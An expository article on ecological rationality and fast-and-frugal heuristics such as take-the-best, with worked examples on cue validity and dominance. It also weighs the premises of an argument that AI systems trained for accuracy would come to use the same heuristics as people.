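# Ecological rationality and whether AI systems would arrive at human heuristics

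## Cues, simple rules and ecological rationality

Ecological rationality is a psychological account of good decision-making, which holds that a decision rule is good to the extent that it fits the structure of the environment in which a person, an animal or a machine uses it. Its proponents mostly study heuristics, decision rules that ignore part of the available information. Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues in Germany developed the account in the 1990s from older work by Herbert Simon and Egon Brunswik. If the fit between rule and environment matters more than the machinery that runs the rule, AI systems could end up with the same heuristics as people.

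### Comparing two options

Much of the research uses a single kind of problem, the paired comparison, in which the decider judges which of two options scores higher on some quantity, called the criterion. The decider cannot observe the criterion when choosing. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) asked which of two German cities, such as Hamburg and Cologne, has more inhabitants. They chose city populations because researchers understand them better than, say, share prices. A doctor deciding which of two patients to treat first faces the same kind of problem.

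Someone who does not know the populations has to use other facts. A fact about an option that helps to predict the criterion is called a cue (a "feature" in machine learning). One example is whether a city has a football team in the top national league. The simplest cues have two values, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a direction, meaning that one value predicts a higher criterion. Having a team predicts a larger population. The cue discriminates between two cities, and so helps to compare them, only when one has a team and the other does not.

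Cue validity measures how far one can trust a cue. Go through all the pairs in which the cue discriminates, and count the pairs in which it points to the correct option (C) and those in which it points to the wrong one (W). The validity is then

$$v = \frac{C}{C + W}.$$

Gigerenzer and Goldstein used the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, which make 3,403 pairs. The football cue discriminates in about 30% of these pairs (roughly 1,020), and in 87% of those the city with the team is larger, so the cue's validity is .87. A cue with a validity of .5 does no better than a coin toss. If a cue's validity v is below .5, the decider is using the cue in the wrong direction, and reversing it raises the validity to 1 − v.

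A cue with high validity may rarely discriminate between the two options in a pair. "Is it the national capital?" has a validity of 1.00 in this set, but only 82 of the 3,403 pairs include Berlin, so the cue discriminates in about 2% of them. Having a university has a validity of only .71 but discriminates in 51% of pairs. Someone who ranks cues by validity alone will often start with a cue that doesn't discriminate between the options.

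### Three rules

Gigerenzer and Goldstein named their main heuristic take-the-best, after the motto "take the best, ignore the rest". It runs like this:

1. Look up both options on the most valid cue.
2. If the cue discriminates, stop there and choose the option it favours.
3. If it does not, move to the next most valid cue and repeat. If the cues run out, guess.

The 1996 version of take-the-best starts with an extra step, in which a decider who has heard of only one of the two cities chooses that one. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, leaves this step out and describes take-the-best as a search rule, a stopping rule and a decision rule. Replacing any of these rules with another produces a different heuristic. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, describe Minimalist, which differs from take-the-best only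 in going through the cues in random order. Both are one-reason rules because the decider chooses on the basis of a single cue, even after looking up several.

Tallying ignores differences in validity:

1. For each option, count the cues that favour it.
2. Choose the option with the higher count.
3. If the counts are equal, guess.

The weighted sum uses everything:

1. Give each cue a weight.
2. For each option, multiply every cue value by the weight of that cue and add up the results.
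3. Choose the option with the larger total, or guess if the totals are equal.

An option with cue values $a_1, \dots, a_n$ gets the score $\sum_i w_i a_i$. Gigerenzer and Goldstein used the cue validities as the weights $w_i$ in one version. In another, they used multiple regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best reproduce the known criterion values. Regression also allows for overlap between cues, so that two cues carrying much the same information do not count twice.

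The rules differ in what a decider must know beforehand. Tallying requires only the direction of each cue, take-the-best also requires the order in which to check them, and the weighted sum requires a numerical weight for each. The rules also differ in how many cues the decider must look up. Take-the-best can stop after one cue, while the other two go through the whole list.

Here are two invented cities, with four of Gigerenzer and Goldstein's cues and the validities they found.

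| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was once an exposition site | .91 | 1 | 0 |
| Has a team in the top football league | .87 | 0 | 1 |
| Is on the intercity rail line | .78 | 0 | 1 |
| Is in the industrial belt | .56 | 1 | 0 |

The three rules give different results from the same four cues. Take-the-best starts with the exposition cue, which discriminates between the cities, so it selects A without using the other rows. Tallying gives a tie, two cues to two, so the choice is a guess. The weighted sum, with validities as weights, is .91 + .56 = 1.47 for A and .87 + .78 = 1.65 for B, so it selects B.

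Take-the-best is noncompensatory, meaning that once the exposition cue favors A, no combination of lower cues can outweigh it. In the weighted sum, two good cues can outweigh the best one if their weights are large enough. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, A would have won by 9 to 6. The table doesn't show which city is actually larger, so it gives no reason to prefer either rule.

When some cue values are unknown, "add up all the cues" does not specify a single rule. In an example from Gigerenzer and Goldstein, a person has heard of two cities, a and b, but knows only some of their cue values. Take-the-best picks a. Counting the positive facts, including recognition, picks b by 3 to 2, and weighting those facts by validity also picks b, by 2.3 to 1.7. But if a known "no" counts against a city and an unknown value counts as zero, the unweighted tally is tied and the weighted sum picks a, by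 1.0 to 0.8.

### Where the ideas came from

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, objected in the 1950s to theories in which a person surveys every option and calculates the best one. His 1955 article *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* treats the organism's limits, such as its computational capacity, as part of what defines a rational choice for it. His alternative to calculating the best option was satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a standard set in advance. *Invariants of Human Behavior* (Simon, 1990) compares human rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task environment as one blade and "the computational capabilities of the actor" as the other. Studying only one of the two is not enough to understand the behaviour.

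Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) argue in *Bounding rationality to the world* that most of those who took up Simon's phrase "bounded rationality" studied only one blade of his scissors, whose two blades are the mind and its environment. Many economists read the phrase as optimisation under constraints, in which a person looking for a used car keeps searching until a further search would cost more than it brings. The buyer would have to foresee what that search would turn up, which can take more knowledge and calculation than the theory Simon was attacking. Many psychologists took the phrase to mean a catalogue of mental errors. Todd and Gigerenzer wanted to study how the mind and its environment fit together.

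The idea of a cue goes back to Egon Brunswik, who worked on perception from the 1930s to the 1950s. A perceiver has no direct access to an object's size or distance and must infer them from fallible signs, or cues. The Brunswik Society (2025) gives the example of predicting the weather from today's temperature and rainfall. Brunswik compared the process to a lens. The object produces many cues, as a source sends out light in many directions, and the perceiver combines them into one judgement, as a lens brings light to a focus.

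Brunswik's statements, collected in *Brunswik's original lens model* (Wolf, 2005), anticipate both take-the-best and its rival, the weighted sum of cues. Brunswik thought that a well-adjusted organism should rely on cues in order of their validity and have many available, so that one can stand in for another. Take-the-best does both, starting with the most valid cue and turning to the next when the current one fails to discriminate. But Brunswik also likened the intuitive judge to a device that computes a multiple correlation, which combines cues much as a weighted sum does.

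The measures differ too. Brunswik's "ecological validity" was a correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates, whereas cue validity in the later work is a share of correct choices among discriminating pairs. (Psychologists now also use "ecological validity" for something else, the extent to which laboratory findings hold outside the laboratory. *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”* traces that usage to Martin Orne.)

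Gigerenzer's research group, the Center for Adaptive Behavior and Cognition at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, combined the two traditions. Its 1999 book *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* and Todd and Gigerenzer's 2000 summary set out the method. The researchers write each heuristic precisely enough to run as a computer program, analyse which environments suit it, measure its accuracy on real data and run experiments to see whether people use it. The programme became best known for less-is-more effects, where a rule that uses less information predicts more accurately than one that uses more.

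From the beginning, the group meant its heuristics to apply to artificial systems as well as living ones. Todd and Gigerenzer open their summary with a procedure that sorts heart-attack patients into high and low risk using at most three yes-or-no questions, about blood pressure, age and a fast heart rhythm. They say the procedure could describe how an unaided doctor thinks, or engineers could build it into an emergency-room machine. But this is a claim about design, and engineers can build a heuristic into a machine that would never have found it on its own.

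They also claim only that the rule is simple. "Choose the city you have heard of" fits on one line, but the recognition memory it depends on may be complex. In 2000, no machine could recognise faces as well as a two-year-old child.

### Fit as the standard

Todd and Gigerenzer define a heuristic as ecologically rational to the degree that its structure is adapted to the structure of an environment. An environment here consists of the options, the cues, the criterion and the statistical relations among them, so two people in the same room can face different environments if they are answering different questions. No heuristic is therefore rational or irrational by itself. Choosing the option one has heard of works for comparing city populations because people hear more about large cities. The same rule amounts to guessing when the quantity is unrelated to how often people hear about the options.

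The word "adapted" can mislead because it may mean either that evolution or learning shaped a rule to suit its environment, or only that the rule does well there. A rule may suit an environment by luck, and one that evolved or was learned may stay in use after the environment has changed. Accuracy tests measure only how well a rule does, so they don't explain how a person or machine came to have a rule that fits.

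Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, explains that the programme needed its own term, "ecological rationality", because "bounded rationality" had come to mean constrained optimisation to one camp and irrationality to another. The economist Vernon Smith independently arrived at the same term but applied it to the workings of traditions, norms and unconscious processes. Gigerenzer also applies it to rules that doctors and managers use deliberately.

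A more familiar standard of rationality is consistency. It typically requires transitivity, meaning that whoever prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a single utility function can represent a person's choices if those choices satisfy a short list of such axioms, and in 1954 Leonard Savage offered a similar list as a guide to how people should choose. The usual defence of consistency is that a person with circular preferences would become a "money pump", paying for swap after swap, ending up with the original item and starting again. However, consistent beliefs can still be false. Someone could believe, without contradiction, that cities with football teams are smaller than those without, and get most comparisons of city size wrong. Under ecological rationality, a rule is judged by how accurate and fast it is in the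 real world and how few cues it needs. Some heuristics that do reasonably well by these measures are inconsistent, among them Minimalist, whose random cue order can lead to circular choices. Gigerenzer would treat the axioms as binding only in what Savage called small worlds, where the decider knows every possible future state and every consequence. He adds that a review with Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig found more than 100 studies of intransitive choice but not one person who had become a money pump. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because only four of over 1,000 articles on preference reversals, a related inconsistency, had tested for costs at all. Gigerenzer grants that a lack of evidence for costs does not show that there are none.

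The heuristics-and-biases programme, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman launched in the early 1970s, is why many people take "heuristic" to mean a source of error. Tversky and Kahneman compared people's answers with logic and probability theory and attributed the discrepancies to heuristics such as availability, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In their best-known problem, participants read a description of a woman named Linda. Most thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, although everyone in the narrower group also belongs to the wider one. Because Linda is invented, answers can be judged only for consistency, not accuracy. Gigerenzer, who acknowledges that he is a party to the dispute, objects to that standard and argues that labels like availability are too vague to run as a program.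 He also says that the error largely disappears when people are asked how many of 100 people like Linda fit each description. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that the flaw lay in people's judgements and not in the norms, and that it would be unwise to insist on models of the exact process. The two sides disagreed less about whether heuristics can work. Tversky and Kahneman repeatedly said that heuristics sometimes succeed, and in 1973 they even called availability an "ecologically valid cue" for judging frequency, as Todd and Gigerenzer acknowledge in a footnote. Todd and Gigerenzer object that the programme did not go on to analyse which environments make such a cue valid.

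## The argument that AI would arrive at human heuristics

The prediction that AI systems would end up with the same heuristics as people needs five premises:

1. In some environments, a simple rule decides at least as well as any rule that uses more information.
2. What makes this so are facts about the environment, not about the decider.
3. An AI system that deals with human affairs meets those same facts.
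4. A learner rewarded for accuracy finds the rule that fits.
5. People use these simple rules.

The conclusion is that AI systems would come to use them too.

No author seems to have stated the whole argument. Psychologists who study heuristics have defended most of the premises separately, usually with people and animals in mind. Gigerenzer and Todd come closest to the conclusion in *Fast and Frugal Heuristics*, where they write that heuristics can model "both living organisms and artificial systems". But they are making the claim about design described earlier, not predicting what a machine would learn.

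### The support for each premise

The best-known evidence that simple rules can do as well as complex ones (premise 1) is a comparison on 20 data sets, reviewed in Gigerenzer and Brighton's *Homo Heuristicus* (2009). One of the tasks was to judge which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average and multiple regression used 7.7, yet take-the-best predicted more accurately. Gigerenzer's group had expected its simplicity to make it slightly less accurate. When they asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists consistently put take-the-best 5 to 10 percentage points behind regression. But the premise is about "any rule that uses more information", and regression is only one such rule. Only a mathematical proof can cover every rival, and the existing proofs apply to environments that meet strict conditions.

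Todd, Fiddick and Krauss (2000) argue in *Ecological rationality and its contents* that the outside world pushes deciders towards simple rules (premise 2). Nobody faces exactly the same situation twice, so a rule has to carry over from old cases to new ones, and rules with few adjustable numbers tend to do this well. The world is also competitive, and time spent on one decision can't be spent on others, so a decider should search for little information. The point about new cases applies equally to computers, but the point about time is weaker for them because it assumes that looking up information takes longer than thinking about it. A program that already has every cue in memory gains little by stopping its search early.

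Some properties that seem to belong to the environment also depend partly on the decider. In *How (far) can rationality be naturalized?*, Gigerenzer and Sturm (2011) place uncertainty in the mind and the environment together, because it depends on how predictable the world is and how much the decider understands. The overlap between cues also depends partly on the decider. Doctors tend to check cues that give much the same information, but they could choose independent ones.

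Deciders with different abilities may also need different rules for the same problem. Gigerenzer and Sturm's example is an ant that has to judge the area of a possible nest, a narrow crack in a rock. A person would use a tape measure, but the ant walks around on an irregular path for a fixed time, leaving a scent trail, and then goes away. When it returns, it takes a different path and judges the area by how often it crosses the old trail. In one study, ants crossed the trail 1.96 times as often in nests half the size, close to the ideal factor of 2.

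Nobody in this literature seems to argue directly that AI systems meet the same facts as people (premise 3), and those facts might differ in at least two ways. One is the amount of data. A program trained on a million patient records and a doctor who has seen a few thousand patients learn from samples of different sizes, even if they treat the same population. As Gigerenzer and Brighton explain, sample size can determine which rule predicts better, because it changes the balance between a rule's systematic error (bias) and its sensitivity to the particular cases it learned from (variance).

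The other difference is what is at stake. In *Made to Measure* (1999), Bullock and Todd imagine students who ask a professor which of two universities' job offers to accept. One professor gives the right answer for 80% of all possible pairs of universities, and a colleague does so for 70%. The students may still do better to ask the colleague if the colleague's mistakes involve pairs that rarely come up or hardly matter. Similarly, a person and a program could need different rules even if they had identical records. A hospital might reward a program equally for every correct diagnosis, while its doctors care most about not missing a rare fatal disease.

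Researchers have proposed ways a learner could settle on a suitable rule (premise 4). Gigerenzer and Sturm describe a theory by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto in which success with a heuristic makes a person more likely to use that whole heuristic again. Todd and colleagues suggest that very simple reinforcement learning (learning from reward) could select the right heuristic for a situation. In both proposals, the learner already has a set of heuristics to choose from. An AI system that starts without them would have to construct the rule as well as choose it.

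*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) presents a method that doesn't require writing a set of heuristics by hand. The researchers had large language models generate tasks with the statistics of everyday human problems. They then derived models adapted to those statistics through meta-learning, which trains a network on many related tasks so that it learns how to learn new ones quickly. They aimed to test whether human learning and decisions come close to ideal inference on natural tasks. A network could pass that test without following take-the-best or any other named heuristic.

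The evidence that people use simple rules (premise 5) is good, but it doesn't cover all people or all tasks. Gigerenzer and Sturm report a study in which Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Mandeep Dhami asked people which of two homes was more likely to be burgled. Each home was described by eight yes-or-no cues, such as whether it had a burglar alarm and whether its letter box was stuffed with post. A rule that weighs and adds all the cues best described 78% of the graduate students, and take-the-best described the other 22%. Among convicted burglars in an English prison, take-the-best described 72%. Police officers who had investigated burglaries relied on it to a similar degree.

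Most students used a different rule from most burglars even though everyone saw the same cues, which is a difficulty for the argument. A defender could reply that the burglars had learned from experience (they reported an average of 57 successful burglaries) and the students hadn't. This would fit the idea that learners find the rule that suits their environment, but the study compared different groups and didn't follow anyone as they learned.

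### Simon's ant

Herbert Simon had given a more general reason to expect behaviour to follow the environment. *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996; first published in 1969) treats anything designed or adapted for a purpose as a meeting point between an inner environment (its parts and how they fit together) and an outer environment (its surroundings). Someone who knows a system's goal and surroundings can often predict what it will do while knowing very little about its insides. For example, white fur hides an animal in snow, so one can guess that many Arctic animals are white without studying their biology.

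Very different inner environments can therefore serve the same goal in the same surroundings. A device that counts to a thousand can be a notched wheel, a row of ten electrical switches or a set of transistors. Computers are Simon's clearest case, because little about a working computer's behaviour except its speed reveals what its parts are made of. In theory, its builder could use neurons, relays or transistors if they were equally reliable and connected in the same way. Simon's example of airplanes and birds suggests a weaker similarity, because both fly but airplanes don't flap their wings.

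The best-known passage in the book describes an ant walking home across a beach. The ant has a general sense of where home is but can't see far ahead, so it takes a crooked path, turning aside for a steep slope and going around a pebble. Drawn on paper, the path looks complicated. Simon argues that the complexity comes from the beach, not the ant, and that another small creature with the same home might well take a similar path. A robot with a few simple rules for dealing with obstacles might do the same.

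Simon then applies the idea to people: "Human beings, viewed as behaving systems, are quite simple." He argues that their behavior over time looks complex mostly because their surroundings are complex. He limits the claim to thinking, leaving out "glands and viscera", and counts most of what a person remembers as part of the environment. That makes the claim easier to defend but less useful for predicting AI, because a person and a program that have stored different things would be in different environments even when they face the same question.

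The robot in Simon's example is about the size of an ant, has similar senses and moves in a similar way. A dog on the same beach would step over a pebble that the ant has to walk around, so the beach determines the path only for creatures that share the ant's relevant limits.

Simon himself says that a system's inner limits "show through" when the environment requires more than the system can do. A bridge in normal use, for example, is just a level surface for vehicles, and people learn how strong its materials are only when they overload it. Human thinking has such limits too. Simon estimates that short-term memory holds about seven familiar items, or only two if the person is interrupted, and that storing a new item in long-term memory takes about eight seconds.

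These limits affect how people solve problems. In one type of experiment, participants see cards with shapes that differ in properties such as colour and size, and have to work out which single property defines a category. Each card can rule out about half of the remaining possibilities, so someone who keeps track of them all could narrow 16 down to one in about four cards. Participants usually have only a few seconds per card and no paper, and they need many more cards than this. Simon blames short-term memory, and predicts that people who had learned the efficient method could use it if they had twenty or thirty seconds per card. A program could store all the possibilities and use that method from the start.

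Simon also discusses a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit and DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. The solver knows only that D is 5. A computer can try all 362,880 ways of assigning the other digits. A person who took a minute over each would need about three years of forty-hour weeks, so people reason from column to column. Since 5 + 5 = 10, T must be 0. In another column O plus E gives O again, which is possible only if E is 0 or 9, and 0 is already taken. Continuing in this way leads to the same answer that the computer finds, 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970, because the puzzle has only one solution. The solver's limits affect only how the solver reaches it.

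### Which differences matter

According to the argument, it makes no difference what substrate runs the rule. "Substrate" could mean the physical material (such as neurons or silicon), the decider's budget of time and memory, or the learning system and its prior (what it assumes about a problem before it sees the data). Simon's examples strongly suggest that the material matters little in itself, but his puzzle shows that the budget can matter a great deal.

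"Arriving at the same heuristics" is also ambiguous, since it can mean making the same choices, using the same information or following the same steps. The person and the computer solving Simon's puzzle reach the same answer by different steps. Two methods can also use the same information and reach different results. For the two invented cities described earlier, tallying and the weighted sum both used all four cues, but tallying gave a tie while the weighted sum selected city B.

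A thought experiment helps separate these possibilities. Suppose a person and a program both receive the cue values and populations of the same 20 cities, and must then compare pairs of cities they haven't seen before. The person takes time to look up each cue and gets tired, while the program can look up cues and do calculations without any time or effort.

Suppose first that four cues should be weighted 8, 4, 2 and 1. The person uses take-the-best and the program adds up the weights. The lower three cues total only 7, so they can never outweigh the top one, and the same holds further down the list. The person and the program therefore make the same choice whenever any cue discriminates between the options. But the program reaches that choice by different steps, using every cue, and rewarding accuracy would not move it toward take-the-best, because switching would not make it more accurate.

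The argument has a gap because its first premise is only that a simple rule does "at least as well", which includes ties. When two rules tie, a learner rewarded only for accuracy may end up with either. It can be expected to use the simple one only if it is penalized for using more information or if the simple rule is more accurate in its environment.

The person and the program could draw different rules from the same 20 cities if they started from different assumptions. The person might treat each cue separately, while the program might assume that cues overlap and try to estimate by how much.

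### Saving effort or gaining accuracy

Supporters of heuristics defend them in two ways, which lead to different predictions about the program. The traditional defence is that people accept a somewhat less accurate answer to save the time and effort of finding information and thinking about it. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson developed this view in the early 1990s, and found that people who use heuristics lose very little accuracy in some environments. On this view, someone with unlimited time should still use all the information.

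The effort defence justifies stopping after one cue for the person in the thought experiment, but not for the program. Real AI systems do have limits, so they might still share some shortcuts with people. But their limits differ from those on time and computation that, according to the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, shape human thinking.

The other defence is that heuristics are sometimes more accurate than complex rules. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that where this happens, minds would gain nothing from complex strategies "even if direct costs and opportunity costs were zero". (Opportunity costs are what the decider gives up by spending time on this decision instead of something else.) If take-the-best predicts the new cities better than adding up all the cues, that is as good a reason for the program to use it as for the person. *Rationality the Fast and Frugal Way* extends the point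 to memory, suggesting that people may be wrong to equate limits with failure and that an unlimited memory could even be disastrous.

Only the accuracy defence makes both the hardware's material and the amount of computation available irrelevant. The learner's prior still matters, since a learner with different assumptions may not find the same rule. Gigerenzer and Brighton claim only that more information or computation lowers accuracy beyond some point, not that using less information is always better.

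Their claim about free computation is also easy to overstate. Free computation can't harm a program that ignores the results when it should, because it can always run take-the-best instead. The harm comes from using the extra information badly. A program with free computation could also try many rules that nobody has yet compared with take-the-best, and one of them might be better than both take-the-best and regression.

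Even if the program settled on take-the-best, it might do so by testing thousands of rules on the 20 cities, which no person would do. The program and a person would then compare cities using the same steps, but they would have learned the rule in very different ways.

Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that chess has a best sequence of moves, but neither a person nor a computer can find it, so both have to rely on heuristics. As an argument that people and machines would share heuristics, this is a version of the effort defence, since a player with unlimited computation could work out the best moves without heuristics. Real chess computers have limited computation, but they have so much more than a person does that they can use methods no human player could carry out.

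Gigerenzer and Sturm think each defence is right about many tasks. A shopper who chooses a phone by price alone may simply be saving effort, and an AI assistant that can read every specification in a second has no reason to copy the shopper. Managers in the airline and clothing industries often use a rule that counts customers as inactive if they haven't bought anything for nine months. When Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim tested the rule, it classified more customers correctly than a statistical model that uses more information. An AI system choosing between the two would do better to use the managers' rule, however much computing power it had.

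## Environments where a simple rule decides as well as a weighted sum

Suppose a decider knows the true weight of every cue, and the criterion is a weighted sum of the cues plus random noise that affects all options alike. On average, no rule that uses the same cues can then make more correct choices than the weighted sum. Take-the-best can equal it by making the same choices, and premise 1 of the argument requires at most that. Three properties explain when the two agree: simple dominance, cumulative dominance and noncompensatory weights.

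All three concern the differences between two options. If options A and B have values $a_i$ and $b_i$ on cue i, the difference is $\Delta_i = a_i - b_i$. The weighted sum selects A when

$$w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2 + \dots + w_n\Delta_n > 0,$$

selects B when the total is negative, and guesses when it is zero. Assume that higher cue values always count in an option's favour, so that all weights are positive, and that the cues run from the largest weight to the smallest. Only the sign of the total affects the choice. A decider can therefore often make the same choice without knowing the exact weights.

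### Dominance

Option A simply dominates option B when

$$\Delta_i \geq 0 \text{ for every cue, and } \Delta_i > 0 \text{ for at least one.}$$

If one house is newer, larger and closer to the station than another, and all three cues predict a higher price, a weighted sum selects the first house whatever the weights. Tallying also selects it, as does take-the-best in any cue order. The choice therefore requires knowing only the direction of each cue.

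Simple dominance, where one option at least matches the other on every cue, becomes rare as the number of cues grows. Baucells, Carrasco and Hogarth (2005), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-attribute Choice*, derive a formula for how often it occurs when cue values are random. If each cue is equally likely to be 1 or 0, it occurs in 72% of pairs with three cues, but in only 11% of pairs with ten. They conclude that simple dominance can't explain why take-the-best does well in environments with many cues.

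Their explanation is cumulative dominance, which also uses the order of the weights. Go down the list of cues and keep a running total of A's lead over B:

$$S_i = \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_i.$$

A cumulatively dominates B when

$$S_i \geq 0 \text{ for every } i, \text{ and } S_i > 0 \text{ for at least one.}$$

A may fall behind on some cues as long as it has a large enough lead on more important ones. *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (Şimşek, 2013) compares two piles of US coins. One has 6 one-dollar coins, 4 fifty-cent coins and 2 ten-cent coins, and the other has 3, 5 and 1. The first pile has fewer fifty-cent coins, so it doesn't simply dominate the second. But its running totals are 6, 10 and 12, against 3, 8 and 9 for the second. Anyone who can rank the coins by value can therefore tell that the first pile is worth more, without knowing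 what any coin is worth.

The proof consists of rewriting the weighted sum in terms of the running totals:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\Delta_i = (w_1 - w_2)S_1 + (w_2 - w_3)S_2 + \dots + (w_{n-1} - w_n)S_{n-1} + w_nS_n.$$

If each weight is smaller than the one before, every bracket is positive. When A cumulatively dominates B, no term is negative and at least one is positive, so the weighted sum selects A. Conversely, if A's running total is negative after some cue, then nearly equal weights on the cues up to that point, and almost no weight on the rest, would make the weighted sum select B. The order of the weights is therefore enough to decide between two options exactly when one cumulatively dominates the other.

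Take-the-best also gets these pairs right. Before the first discriminating cue all differences are zero, so the running total at that cue equals the difference on it. If A cumulatively dominates B, this difference must favour A, and take-the-best stops there and selects A. Tallying compares only the final totals, so it either selects A or finds a tie and guesses.

Hogarth and Karelaia (2003), in *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies*, examined every possible pair of options for small numbers of yes-or-no cues. Three cues give eight profiles, from 000 to 111, and so 28 pairs. Simple dominance decides 19 of them and cumulative dominance 27. The exception is 100 against 011, where one option has the best cue and the other has the remaining two. With four cues, simple dominance decides 65 of the 120 pairs and cumulative dominance 110. Take-the-best with the cues in the right order can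 therefore differ from the weighted sum on at most ten of the 120 pairs, whatever the exact weights. Even with ten random cues, cumulative dominance holds in 67% of pairs, compared with 11% for simple dominance.

### Noncompensatory weights

Dominance is a property of a pair of options. Noncompensatory weights are a property of the whole environment, and they make take-the-best agree with the weighted sum on every pair. Each weight has to exceed the sum of all later ones:

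$$w_i > w_{i+1} + w_{i+2} + \dots + w_n \quad \text{for every } i < n.$$

Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved the result for yes-or-no cues, assuming that take-the-best checks the cues in the order of their weights. Let k be the first cue that discriminates, and suppose it favours A. The earlier differences are all zero, $\Delta_k$ is 1, and no later difference can be lower than −1. So

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\Delta_i = w_k + \sum_{i>k} w_i\Delta_i \;\geq\; w_k - \sum_{i>k} w_i \;>\; 0,$$

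and the weighted sum selects A, just as take-the-best does. If no cue discriminates, both rules guess.

The weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier thought experiment satisfy the condition, so even 1000 beats 0111, by 8 to 7. These weights are the place values of binary numbers, so each profile is a number from 0 to 15 written in binary. Take-the-best compares two profiles the way people compare 5,210 with 4,987, by finding the first digit from the left that differs.

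Weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 break the condition, because 4 is less than 3 + 2 + 1. Take-the-best now selects the lower-scoring option in three of the 120 pairs:

| Take-the-best selects | Other option | Weighted scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0111 | 4 against 6 |
| 1000 | 0110 | 4 against 5 |
| 1001 | 0111 | 5 against 6 |

In five more pairs the scores are equal, so either choice is equally good. The rules agree on the remaining 112. The option that take-the-best selects is never more than 2 points worse than the other on a scale from 0 to 10. The rules disagree more often when the weights are closer to equal. With weights of 28, 26, 25 and 21, they disagree on all ten pairs that cumulative dominance does not settle.

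How much this matters depends on which options exist as well as the weights. Hogarth and Karelaia constructed a population of 16 options with three cues, where two options have the profile 100 and six have 011. If the lower two cues together outweigh the top one, take-the-best chooses wrongly in all 12 pairs that combine these profiles. Its expected accuracy is 80%, whereas with the same weights it would be 96% in a population with one option of each profile.

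Hogarth and Karelaia's hybrid rule does better there. It tallies first and uses take-the-best only to break ties. With three yes-or-no cues, it makes the same choices as the weighted sum whenever the lower two weights add up to more than the top one. If the top weight is larger than the other two together, take-the-best alone makes the same choices as the weighted sum. When all the weights are equal, tallying alone is equivalent to the weighted sum.

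Martignon and Hoffrage's result fails for cues with more than two values. Suppose A leads B by 0.1 on a cue with a weight of 8 and trails by 1 on a cue with a weight of 4. The difference between their weighted sums is 0.8 − 4 = −3.2, so B scores higher, but take-the-best stops at the first cue and selects A.

Take-the-best's accuracy also depends on the order of the cues. It ranks them by validity, which ignores any overlap between them, and this ranking can differ from the order of the regression weights. Hogarth and Karelaia calculated how much accuracy a wrong order loses for four cues with noncompensatory weights. Take-the-best chooses correctly in every pair when the order is correct, but in only 63% of pairs when it is reversed. Averaged over all 24 possible orders, it is right in 79% of pairs, slightly less than the 81% for tallying, which needs no order. Most of the benefit comes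 from identifying the best cue, since any order that starts with it gives at least 87% accuracy.

### How common these structures are

Şimşek looked for the three structures in 51 data sets from fields including medicine, ecology, business and sport. Each data set had 12 to 601 objects and 3 to 21 cues. For each pair of objects, or small batch of pairs in the larger data sets, Şimşek fitted a linear rule to the other objects, using regression with a penalty on large weights to make the rule less sensitive to chance patterns in the data. The resulting weights were good estimates of the true ones. Şimşek ran the analysis on the original data, which were mostly numerical, and again after splitting each numerical cue at the median to make it a yes-or-no cue.

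The table shows the mean across data sets, with the median in brackets. The last two rows compare the fitted rule with a rule that checks the cues in order of their fitted weights and decides by the first one that discriminates.

| | Original cues | Yes-or-no cues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with simple dominance | 25% (16%) | 51% (54%) |
| Pairs with cumulative dominance | 58% (62%) | 87% (89%) |
| Pairs where the first discriminating cue gives the same choice as the weighted sum | 83% (85%) | 93% (96%) |
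| Accuracy of deciding on that cue, relative to the weighted sum | 93.5% (96.1%) | 97.6% (99.6%) |

The dominance figures include pairs in which the options are equivalent, so every rule has to guess. Many other pairs come close to dominance. For example, if nine of ten cues favour one option, the weighted sum will almost certainly select it. When Şimşek also counted pairs in which cumulative dominance was 99% certain to predict the choice, the mean share for cumulative dominance in the original data rose from 58% to 74%.

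Noncompensatory weights, in contrast, were rare. On average, 17% of the fitted rules for yes-or-no cues had them, and in 32 of the 51 data sets fewer than 1% did. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) reports them in 4 of an earlier collection of 20 data sets, all of which Şimşek included. Martignon and Hoffrage's theorem therefore applies to few real environments, though its conclusion nearly holds in many. The theorem requires the top cue to decide the choice even when every other cue favors the other option. Real cues tend to favor the same option, and pairs of options with such a conflict are rare. Cumulative dominance explains most of the agreement between the simple rule and the weighted sum.

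The figures for yes-or-no cues overstate the case for take-the-best. Splitting the cues at the median discards information, which lowered the mean accuracy of the full linear rule from 79% to 74%. The two rules agree more often after the split partly because the weighted sum has less information to use. A program that has the exact numbers would usually do better to use them. The figures for numerical cues depend on how the cues are scaled. Measuring garden size in hectares instead of square metres changes that cue's weight and can change the order of the cues. Şimşek rescaled every cue to run from 0 to 1, which is reasonable but not the only option.

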